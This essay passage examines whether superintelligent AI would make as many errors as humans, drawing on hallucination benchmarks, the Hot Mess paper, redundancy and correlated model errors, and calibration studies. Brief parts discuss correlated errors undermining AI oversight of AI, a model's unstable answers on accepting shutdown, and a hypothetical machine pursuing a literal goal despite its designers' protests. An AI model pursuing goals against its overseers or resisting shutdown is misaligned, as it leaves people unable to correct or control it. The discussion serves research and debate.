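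The incentives are also changing. The index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which matches a t of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' rule. Artificial Analysis also ranks models by a broader score that combines many tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of that score and avoiding hallucinations a separate 5%. For a model with an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 10%, a guess raises the combined score on average only if it is more than about 59% likely to be right. Companies that want to top this ranking now have some reason to teach their models to decline questions when they are unsure.

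One well-known kind of hallucination may have almost disappeared. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Researchers retested 50 strange behaviours from earlier papers and found that the newest models almost never cite academic sources that don't exist. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly gone, typically about 16 months after they were first described. However, models had become more likely to approve of users' preferences. The analysis had not been peer reviewed.

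The medical AI researcher Maxim Topaz cautioned that invented references in scientific papers have nevertheless increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. If a model invents references a tenth as often but people ask it for twenty times as many, it will invent twice as many in total.

These tests compare models with each other, not with people, so they can't show whether machines make as many false claims as we do. They also measure memory, whereas a person at work would look up most of these facts, as would many AI systems.

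### When someone has to act

A machine that can decline to answer a question may still have to act. Suppose the mine detector sounds its alarm, there is a 27% chance of a mine, and the ship is moving too fast to wait for a second reading. If a detour costs $1,000 and hitting a mine costs $10 million, the captain should make a detour whenever the chance of a mine is above 1 in 10,000. She will steer around something harmless after 73% of these alarms. Counting those detours as errors would give her a high error rate, even though she never believed any particular object was a mine. A superintelligence with only the same information should also make the detour.

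Declining to answer can also leave somebody else to make the mistake. Suppose a doctor asks a machine which of two illnesses a patient has, and must begin treatment today. The machine's best guess is 80% likely to be right and the doctor's is 60% likely. If the machine declines because it isn't 90% sure, it avoids making a mistake, but the patient's chance of getting the wrong treatment doubles from 20% to 40%. It would do better to give its best guess and tell the doctor that it is 80% sure.

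## How errors change as systems take on harder tasks

If a machine took on harder tasks each time it improved, it might go on failing about as often as before. Similarly, when a surgeon moves from removing appendixes to transplanting hearts, more of her patients may die even though she has become a better surgeon.

### The argument from harder problems

The 2025 essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* argues in four steps that a superintelligence would keep failing.

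1. Skill comes from failure. Someone can memorise a book about riding a bicycle and still fall off. The essay's author separates knowing facts from knowing how to do something, and holds that any mind learns the second by trying, failing and adjusting.
2. There is always a harder problem. A system that has mastered one kind of task can move on to another in which it has no practice.
3. Generalisation is imperfect, so what a system learned on its old tasks carries over only partly to the new ones.
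4. Judging one's own competence is hard. A system can't simply avoid the tasks it would fail, because it often won't know which ones they are.

The second step resembles Deutsch's view that progress has no limit. The commenters on the essay mostly accepted it and questioned the first.

One commenter pointed out that knowing more facts reduces the number of failures needed to learn a skill, which is why schools and books are useful. The commenter thinks existing data contain a lot of know-how that nobody has extracted, perhaps enough to work out how to do many things no human has tried. One small example dates from 1986, when the information scientist Don Swanson read two sets of medical papers that didn't cite each other and inferred that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. A small trial later supported his inference.

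The same commenter noted that some plans need only one success. A machine could think for the equivalent of 1,000 years and then make 100 attempts at once. If each attempt independently had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all 100 would fail would be about one in 38,000, so the machine would almost certainly succeed despite its high error rate.

Another commenter suggested that simulation could replace trial and error. A simulated cell might contain billions of atoms, but they all follow the same few rules, so it takes relatively little data to learn them. A machine could then use simulated atoms to learn about molecules, molecules to learn about cells, and so on up to people and the whole world. The one exception, according to the commenter, is that a machine couldn't safely simulate a smarter superintelligence, because simulating one would mean building it. The argument is strongest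 for atoms, because atoms of the same kind are identical. People differ from one another, and each step up from atoms relies on approximations that someone has to check against the real thing.

The essay's author replied that facts mostly come from someone trying something and writing down what happened, so existing knowledge wouldn't help with anything radically new. That seems too strong. Apollo 11 landed people on the moon at the first attempt, after earlier flights had tested most of the equipment and the astronauts had crashed many times in simulators. They did learn from failure, but mostly in settings where failure did little harm. A superintelligence could presumably arrange this better than NASA did, but only for tasks it knew how to rehearse.

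The author thinks superintelligence would be more dangerous than people fear, and added a footnote to clarify this because some readers took the essay to mean the opposite. In the author's view, a superintelligence could overpower us, as people usually imagine, and it could also kill everyone by accident while attempting physics it hadn't mastered. The author doubts that people would recognise such a mistake in time to stop it. A machine that knew it might destroy itself could become cautious and refuse some requests, but by the fourth step it might not know about the risk.

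### Ability minus difficulty

A simple formula can separate a system's gains in ability from the effect of attempting harder tasks. Examiners use it to compare students who took different tests, and chess ratings use a similar formula.

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a person's ability is 2 points above the difficulty of her tasks, so she succeeds 88% of the time. A machine whose ability is 3 points higher than hers will succeed at the same tasks 99.3% of the time, so it will fail about one-eighteenth as often. If its tasks are also 3 points harder, its ability is again 2 points above their difficulty, so it will succeed 88% of the time.

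Whether a superintelligence would err as often as humans do on the tasks it actually takes on, which is reading (c) of the claim, therefore depends on who chooses the tasks. If a hospital buys a better machine to read the scans that doctors used to read, the error rate on those scans will fall and stay down, because the new machine doesn't make patients' illnesses harder to diagnose.

The result is different if the machine or its owner chooses the tasks that pay best. Suppose a task 2 points below a worker's ability pays $100, each extra point of difficulty raises the pay by about 22%, and a failure pays nothing.

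| Lead over the task | Chance of failure | Pay for success | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | $55 | $55 |
| 3 | 5% | $82 | $78 |
| 2 | 12% | $100 | $88 |
| 1.4 | 20% | $113 | $90 |
| 1 | 27% | $122 | $89 |
| 0 | 50% | $149 | $75 |

The worker earns most by choosing tasks that she fails 20% of the time. At that level, making the task a hundredth of a point harder raises the pay by 0.2% and lowers her chance of success by the same proportion, so she gains nothing from the change. For a machine with 3 more points of ability, every figure for pay would be 82% higher, but the best lead would still be 1.4. The machine would therefore also fail 20% of the time, as would a machine of any other ability.

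This is the best case for reading (c), but it depends on several assumptions. The reward for success must keep rising at the same rate as tasks get harder, however hard they get. If nobody wants tasks beyond some level of difficulty, further ability will only reduce the error rate. The harm from failure must also stay small. If the harm from each failure is nine times the reward for a success, the best failure rate falls from 20% to 1.7%. That rate is again the same for every level of ability, so a person and a machine would still make errors equally often, but far less often than before. And if the harm from a failure grows faster than the reward for success as tasks get harder, more capable workers should fail less often than others.

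A system that chooses its own tasks also needs an accurate estimate of how far its ability exceeds each task's difficulty. If it estimates a lead of 1.4 points when it is only level with the task, it will fail half the time. A superintelligence that overestimated its ability could fail more often than a person who stuck to familiar work.

### Systematic errors and inconsistent ones

An error rate doesn't show whether a system always makes the same mistakes. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed what he called the hot mess theory, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, meaning that their actions are harder to explain as the pursuit of a single goal.

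His first evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four listed 60 AI models, well-known humans, other living things and institutions. Five others ranked everything on the lists by intelligence, and the last six ranked it by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Things that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence, and this was true separately of living creatures, AI models and organisations. But these rankings are the impressions of 11 people. They also concern coherence rather than mistakes, and a company with 50 unrelated products may seem incoherent without getting much wrong.

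Sohl-Dickstein then helped to test the idea on machines. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a fixed model the same task many times and divided its errors into bias and variance, as in the example of the depth sounder. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

One measure of error-incoherence uses programming tasks, where a model's code has to pass a set of tests. Suppose a model attempts a task 30 times, and its code passes test A in 27 attempts and never passes test B. On test A, the average result is 0.9, which is 0.1 short of perfect, so bias² is 0.01. The variance is 0.09. On test B, bias² is 1 and the variance is 0, because the model fails every time. The total error is 1.10, of which variance accounts for 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 8%.

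Now suppose a better model always passes test B and performs as before on test A. The total error falls from 1.10 to 0.10, and the error-incoherence rises from 8% to 90%. It rises because the systematic error on test B is gone and most of the remaining error is inconsistent. The better model is no less consistent than the old one on either test. Error-incoherence can therefore rise while the number of mistakes falls sharply.

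### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tests included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set. The Anthropic and OpenAI models could give a probability for each option, so they could express doubt instead of switching between answers.

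The researchers then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them. On every type of task, errors were less consistent when the model reasoned longer. On the programming tasks, errors were also less consistent when the model took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for it, the researchers compared attempts at the same question, split at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Telling a model to reason for longer raised accuracy, and it made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4.

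In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. By the test for belief described earlier, it had no stable belief on the matter. Many of the wrong answers models give after long reasoning may also be slips rather than false beliefs.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts could scatter more because of the questions, regardless of who is answering. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the four options, while a long one could be made to support any of them. The post doesn't test this explanation, and the comparison between longer and shorter attempts doesn't rule it out.

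Inconsistent errors can also have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that loses track of something it read much earlier, one that never looks for the information it needs, and one that has all the information but weighs it wrongly. The post predicts that the first causes most of the inconsistency in long tasks. It proposes repeating the forgotten information just before the model decides to see whether the error disappears, but doesn't report having run this experiment. If the error usually disappeared, a better memory might prevent many of these mistakes without improving the model's reasoning.

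### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to find out how errors change with model size. They grouped the general knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them.

Larger models had lower error in every group, and error fell fastest on the hardest questions. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, because variance fell more slowly than bias, though this trend was noisy. Results were similar on the science questions and for Google's Gemma 3 models, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become less consistent with size on the hardest general knowledge questions.

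These results are evidence against reading (b), that machines must err as often as people on the same tasks, because they show no sign that error stops falling as models grow. They provide little evidence about reading (c), because every model answered the same questions.

The researchers also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by moving downhill in small steps. The surface was steep in some directions and shallow in others. The models learned from 20,000 examples of the procedure. Each model then had to take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using its output from one step as the input to the next.

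Larger models followed the right path for longer and ended closer to the bottom of the bowl, but increasing model size reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Because each step started from the result of the last, a small early slip could affect everything after it. This is a reasonable picture of one way long tasks go wrong, though the models' task was far simpler than designing a drug.

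### Averaging away the variance

If errors are inconsistent, averaging repeated attempts should reduce them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

Suppose bias² and variance each make up half of a system's error. Averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance by a factor of 32 and leave about 52% of the original error. Averaging a million attempts would still leave 50%. A superintelligence could therefore remove most of its slips by averaging, but none of the errors it makes every time.

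The method also needs attempts that can be repeated and averaged, such as 32 answers to the same exam question. Hägele and colleagues expect this to be a problem for AI systems that act in the world, where steps such as sending an email often can't be undone. A machine could still average its plans before acting, which would help with errors in planning but not with slips in carrying out the plan.

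### How far the results extend

RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the word "incoherent" misleads readers. He imagines a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

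In the comments, a member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested something like "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, called parts of it sloppy, and revised it. He defended the paper itself, writing that its measure concerns what errors look like when they happen, and that AI companies are already working hard on how often they happen.

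RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about how model size affects the consistency of errors. RobertM counts most of the experiments as showing that larger models' errors became more consistent or stayed the same. For Gemma 3 on one test, consistency improved with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that it depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose in two of the three main settings. Those two were the survey of 11 judges and the tiny models on the bowl. In the setting closest to real use, the result was mixed, so the evidence that more capable machines make less consistent errors is weak.

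A commenter on RobertM's post also objected that varied behaviour is sometimes best. A player who always chose rock in rock, paper, scissors would be perfectly consistent and would lose to anyone who noticed. The objection doesn't apply to the exam questions or the programming tests, where any departure from the right answer is an error, but it would apply if someone used the same measure on a superintelligence that was negotiating or playing a game.

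Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers can extrapolate at least partly from these models to a superintelligence. Trends measured on small systems have often continued in much larger ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. RobertM thinks the experiments provide almost no evidence about superintelligence. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the most capable available when the researchers did the work in the summer of 2025, but both companies have since replaced them. Newer models may behave differently, particularly if their developers have trained them on long tasks, where the inconsistency was greatest.

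### Strange intelligence

The formula for success treats ability as a single number, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no such number exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. The number of possible goals and environments is vast, and there is no neutral way to weight them. Humans do badly at many of them. For example, we can't work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads or find our way by sensing electric fields.

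Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar" and AI systems "strange", because these systems combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make. In one of their examples, researchers alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program names the wrong object. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the pictures that people can't see, although critics have taken the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these failures to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

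If they are right, a count of errors depends heavily on which tasks the test includes. Suppose a doctor misreads 10% of scans but gets only 0.1% of simple counting tasks wrong, while a machine misreads 1% of scans and gets 5% of the counting tasks wrong.

| Test | Doctor's error rate | Machine's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% scans, 10% counting | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| 10% scans, 90% counting | 1.1% | 4.6% |

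The machine makes far fewer mistakes on the first test and far more on the second, although neither of them has changed.

Hägele and colleagues found a small sign that different tasks are hard for machines and people. The models reasoned for about the same length of time across the three categories of science questions that people had rated hardest, so the human ratings were a poor guide to which questions would take the models longest. The models matched each other much better, and a question that made one company's model reason for a long time tended to do the same to another's. Reasoning length is only a rough measure of difficulty, but if different tasks are hard for machines and people, the formula needs a separate difficulty for each.

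Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain strange, with extraordinary strengths and some lasting weaknesses. They think this is much more likely than a system that beats people at virtually everything, which Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. This prediction is less secure than their argument about measurement. They base it on the differences between brains and computers, but those differences show only that some tasks will be harder for machines than others. A machine might still do even its hardest tasks better than we do. A calculator works very differently from a brain, yet it is better at every kind of sum it can do. Developers also fix odd failures once people report them, as they seem to have done with invented academic references.

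Strange errors are also easier to notice than errors that people share. An examiner today would immediately mark a machine wrong for answering that "strawberry" has two Rs. But an astronomer in 1400 would have marked it right for answering that Mars circles the Earth, and would have marked the correct answer wrong.

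## Whether a machine could detect and correct its own errors

A machine that checks its own work could fail to correct its false beliefs, just as an examiner can't correct a student's false belief if the examiner shares it. Irving nevertheless argues in *Increasingly bizarre typos?* that future AIs will be almost immune to bad errors. His is the strongest argument against the idea that a superintelligence would make as many mistakes as humans, because it doesn't require the machine to get everything right the first time.

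Irving published the post on his website, naml.us. He probably wrote it in the second half of the 2010s, since it mentions Deep Dream, an image program that Google released in 2015. According to 80,000 Hours, he is now chief scientist of Resolution, which works on making superintelligent machines act as people intend.

Irving begins the post with his own typos, which are often wrong words rather than misspellings. He says people make mistakes on every scale, from a misspelling to a program built on a false assumption or a wrong political view held for decades. They catch most of these quickly but reinforce some of the ones they miss.

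### How redundancy removes errors

Suppose several judges answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is wrong when two or all three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each judge is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three judges is wrong 2.8% of the time. The majority of five is wrong 0.86% of the time, and the majority of 23 is wrong less than once in a million questions. Majority voting reduces errors here only because each judge is right more often than not. If each were wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three would be wrong 65% of the time.

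A vote counter built from unreliable parts can also miscount. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann proved that engineers could still build a reliable computer from such parts if each part's error rate was below a certain threshold. In the 1990s Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or proved a similar result for quantum computers.

A simplified example shows where a threshold comes from. Suppose a self-correcting block fails only when two of its parts fail together, and 100 pairs of parts could cause this. If each part fails with probability p, the block fails with a probability of about 100p², which is lower than p only when p is below a threshold of 1 in 100. When p is 1 in 1,000, the block fails 1 time in 10,000. A bigger block built the same way from these blocks fails 1 time in a million, and a still bigger one 1 time in ten billion. But when p is 1 in 50, the block fails 1 time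 in 25, which is more often than a single part.

If each level of error correction needs twenty times as many parts, three levels need 8,000 times as many and make errors ten million times rarer. Irving concludes that a modest amount of error correction is almost as good as an unlimited amount.

Error correction matters most for long chains of reasoning. If each step of a 1,000-step plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the plan has a 63% chance of containing a mistake. If error correction lowers the error rate for each step to one in a million, that chance falls to 0.1%.

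Irving thinks humans have some error correction, but that it is uneven and falls short of the threshold in many areas. A machine that designed itself could add error correction wherever it was needed.

He also considers whether so much correction would make a mind less creative. Too many errors soon turn a train of thought into noise, but he suggests that with too few, a promising idea may die out before the mind has explored it. He therefore expects the best error rate for having ideas to be close to the threshold. A mind near the threshold can recheck an important thought more carefully until it finds the remaining errors, much as a mathematician turns a hunch into a proof.

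### Whether a large team of people could do the same

The judges in this arithmetic could also be people. Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed whether people could compute reliably this way. One suggested that humans can solve any problem a computer can, because they can follow a computer's instructions by hand. Another objected that people are too inaccurate. A third replied that if people get each mechanical step wrong 5% of the time, they can organise the work so that those errors don't ruin the result. The objector, who had once simulated a simple computer by hand for a class, expected even a massive team to struggle, and added that double-entry bookkeeping is painfully slow and full of errors.

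For arithmetic, history supports the more optimistic view that errors can be detected and corrected. From 1938, the Mathematical Tables Project in New York employed up to 450 people, most with little mathematical training, to calculate tables by hand. Its repeated checks made the published tables very accurate.

People can check a task by having others repeat each step only when they can split it into small, explicit steps. A doctor can't do this with a hunch about a patient. A machine could save its state just before a doubtful thought and rerun the thought many times. This would help only if the runs didn't all go wrong in the same way.

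### Mistakes that models share

Suppose a false belief makes every judge wrong on the same 5% of questions. The judges also make independent mistakes on the other questions, which bring each judge's overall error rate to 10%.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong, all mistakes independent | Majority wrong, half of each judge's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
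| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

If every judge gets the same 5% of questions wrong, a majority vote will be wrong at least 5% of the time, no matter how many judges there are. Repeated attempts by a single model have the same problem. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging doesn't remove the errors a model makes every time. Models from different companies might share fewer mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In the other set, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

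More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend. If it continues, machines will become worse at catching each other's mistakes as they approach superintelligence. But some of the trend may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error, and good models will both give the true answer more often.

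*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one. The comparison puts voting at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the 14 weaker models could outvote the best one.

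Statisticians can convert a correlation between errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even a million judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. If the models had been equally accurate but made independent errors, their vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

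In this test, the right answer was the one most of 100 people had given, and those people disagreed on many questions. Some of the models' shared mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on Kohli's three sets of questions, but the comparison favours humans because people's answers defined what was right.

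Using more varied models helps less than expected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judged which of two answers was better, and their votes together gave only as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. Having the same developer, instructions or training run didn't fully explain the errors they shared.

People share mistakes too. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that different people had written separately for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

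### Shared errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas other research has typically found 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated simply because nobody could have foreseen the events. If both gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads, for example, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because both forecasts would miss each result by the same amount in the same direction.

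A crowd of people on the forecasting site Metaculus made better forecasts than the best of the three models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against the model's 0.161. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The people could follow the news, while the models had only the question and some background.

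A crowd of models can also forecast well. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The experiment covered only 31 questions, so it could have missed a fairly large difference.

### Why wrong answers scatter in mathematics

The best evidence for Irving's side comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), the model Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from an American school competition. Its most common answer was right on 11 problems. When the model scored its own solutions and chose the one with the highest score, it was right on only 9. Liu then had four models, including Qwen3, solve each problem separately, and used their agreement to choose among the 12 solutions. This gave the right answer on 17 problems, the most that any method of choosing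 could achieve, because all 12 solutions to each of the other 13 problems were wrong.

Liu reports that different models still had an advantage over repeated attempts by one model when they were equally accurate, which suggests that the advantage didn't come only from the other models being better at mathematics. Models that make separate errors in a calculation rarely agree, because a wrong answer can be almost any number. They are more likely to agree on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong options.

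Voting can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. Suppose three models are all wrong on the same 10% of problems, and on each of those problems, each model independently has a 50% chance of choosing the same tempting wrong answer. They will all choose that answer on 10% × 0.5³, or about 1.3%, of all problems. If the chance is 90%, the figure rises to 7.3%. Liu found unanimous wrong answers on none of the competition problems, 3% of graduate science questions, and 14% of general knowledge questions with ten options.

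A superintelligence could look for checkers that fail in different ways, for example by training them on different data. This would be easiest on problems where it already knew the answers, because it could measure which errors the checkers shared.

### Which mistakes a machine could recognise

Irving also assumes that recognising an error in a thought is often much easier than having the thought. For example, finding a setting of the 80 switches that opens the safe from the section on computing time might take millions of years, but anyone can check a proposed setting by trying the door.

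Some claims about the same safe are much harder to check. One failed try doesn't prove that no setting opens it, and there may be no short proof. A machine could therefore recognise a wrong setting immediately and still be unable to tell whether it had been wrong to stop looking for the right one.

Checking is most reliable in formal mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each step. Unless the kernel itself has a fault, it rejects any false step, whether a human or a machine wrote it.

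Even here, people can weaken the check. Irving (2025) posted a few lines of code in which Lean proved a contradiction. The code used a shortcut that accepts the result of a compiled program instead of having the kernel do the calculation. The kernel calculated a number as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, while the shortcut gave 1. Anyone who accepts both results can prove any statement. Mathematicians can avoid this by not using the shortcut, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

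Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 in this way. A machine can check that its probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 100%, but they could add up and still both be badly wrong. Deep theories are even harder to check, because a false theory can fit all the evidence so far. In these cases the machine has to wait for events or do experiments, as we do.

Irving concedes that "error" is a fuzzy concept for human-like thought, and that defining it in general would be as hard as formally specifying AI. But he thinks the worst human errors come from failing to act on known problems. Scientists recognised climate change, for example, but the political system failed to act. A machine could have much better connections between the part that notices a mistake and the part that acts. This would help with mistakes that some part of the machine had noticed, but not with a false theory that every part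 accepted.

Checking isn't always easier for today's models, either. Liu tested Qwen3 on seven sets of questions, most of them in mathematics. On five sets, Qwen3 did worse when it scored its own solutions than when it took its most common answer. On the other two, the methods did about equally well.

A checker also has to avoid flagging right answers. Suppose a machine answers 100,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong, and its checker flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It will flag 90 wrong answers and 4,995 right ones, so reversing every flagged answer would create far more mistakes than it fixed. As errors become rarer, the machine needs a checker with fewer false alarms, or a second check on the answers the first one flags.

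### What checking costs

A machine with plenty of computing power might need only a small share of it for repeated checks. If the judges' mistakes were independent, 23 judges would use 23 times as much computing power as one and together make mistakes about 200,000 times less often. Irving says only that a machine could do this for important decisions, and it needn't put the same effort into trivial ones.

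A machine could also check only the answers it is least sure of. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and 80 of those are among the 200 it is least sure of. Carefully checking those 200 could remove 80% of the mistakes with a fifth of the work of checking every answer.

More computing power doesn't help when a machine has to act before it can finish checking, as trading programs did when they misread a tweet about a past war. It also may not help much when the check depends on events in the world. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than we do may still have to wait five years.

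### How well models know when they are wrong

Selective checking works only if a machine's confidence reliably indicates where its mistakes are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions had unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

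| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses at 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. The best models did about as well as the human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, though one person can't represent humans in general.

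The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that was right 90% of the time and always gave 100% confidence would score 0.10, better than anyone in the table, despite being overconfident.

This may explain an apparent conflict with another test. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8% of the time, and its average confidence was also 83.8%. When the researchers grouped its answers by confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.7 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had tied with Claude on the Brier score, reported high confidence almost regardless of whether it was right.

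More capable models aren't always better calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model in a generation consistently scored better than the smaller one, and that more reasoning generally helped. But Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, did worse than the previous generation's models.

A machine that can judge its chances of success before starting a task can also avoid some mistakes by declining it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks. All the models were overconfident. Most could tell better than chance which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites another study in which models that reasoned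 better were no more aware of their limits.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, each of which it could accept or decline. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and the researchers chose jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each. A model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer, while one that accepted every job would average nothing.

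The models could see how their earlier jobs had turned out. GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident and earned almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the offers and earned more, although it hadn't become better at telling which jobs it could do. All the models made roughly rational choices given their estimates of success, so they lost money mainly because those estimates were too high.

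Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through longer software tasks. A person who has spent all day on a repair may also become too sure that it will hold. Developers have since released more capable models, which may do better.

### Doubt about beliefs and doubt about goals

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that a superintelligence would know that its reasoning could fail. He criticizes a well-known thought experiment in which people tell a machine to make humans happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The machine goes ahead even though people protest.

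Loosemore thinks that stories like this rely on a "doctrine of logical infallibility", in which a machine treats its conclusions as final even when strong evidence suggests that its reasoning went wrong. A superintelligence would know that its concepts may not match the world exactly, that its probabilities contain errors and that new information can overturn what it believes. It would also know that it sometimes has to stop a search early, and that where it stops can change the answer. He argues that it couldn't know all this and still act as if it were infallible, because it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to use many different considerations to correct any one conclusion.

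In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that the machine in the story can have perfectly humble beliefs. It understands that its programmers consider the drip a mistake, and it may change its mind about many facts. But its goal is to make humans happy as its code defines happiness, not to do what its programmers meant. Another critic suggested that Loosemore was really describing infallible goals.

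Loosemore answered that he meant exactly the kind of machine that holds to a literal goal despite overwhelming evidence that its plan defeats the goal's purpose. He added that a machine that planned so poorly would behave too incoherently to become dangerous.

The critics have the better argument about goals. A machine can accurately predict what a drip does to people and still have a goal that its designers regret giving it. If it correctly believes that the drip will produce what counts as happiness in its code, it has no false belief, and the designers made the mistake. But if its goal is to do what the designers meant, then it has a false belief when it misreads their wishes, and their protests are evidence against that belief.

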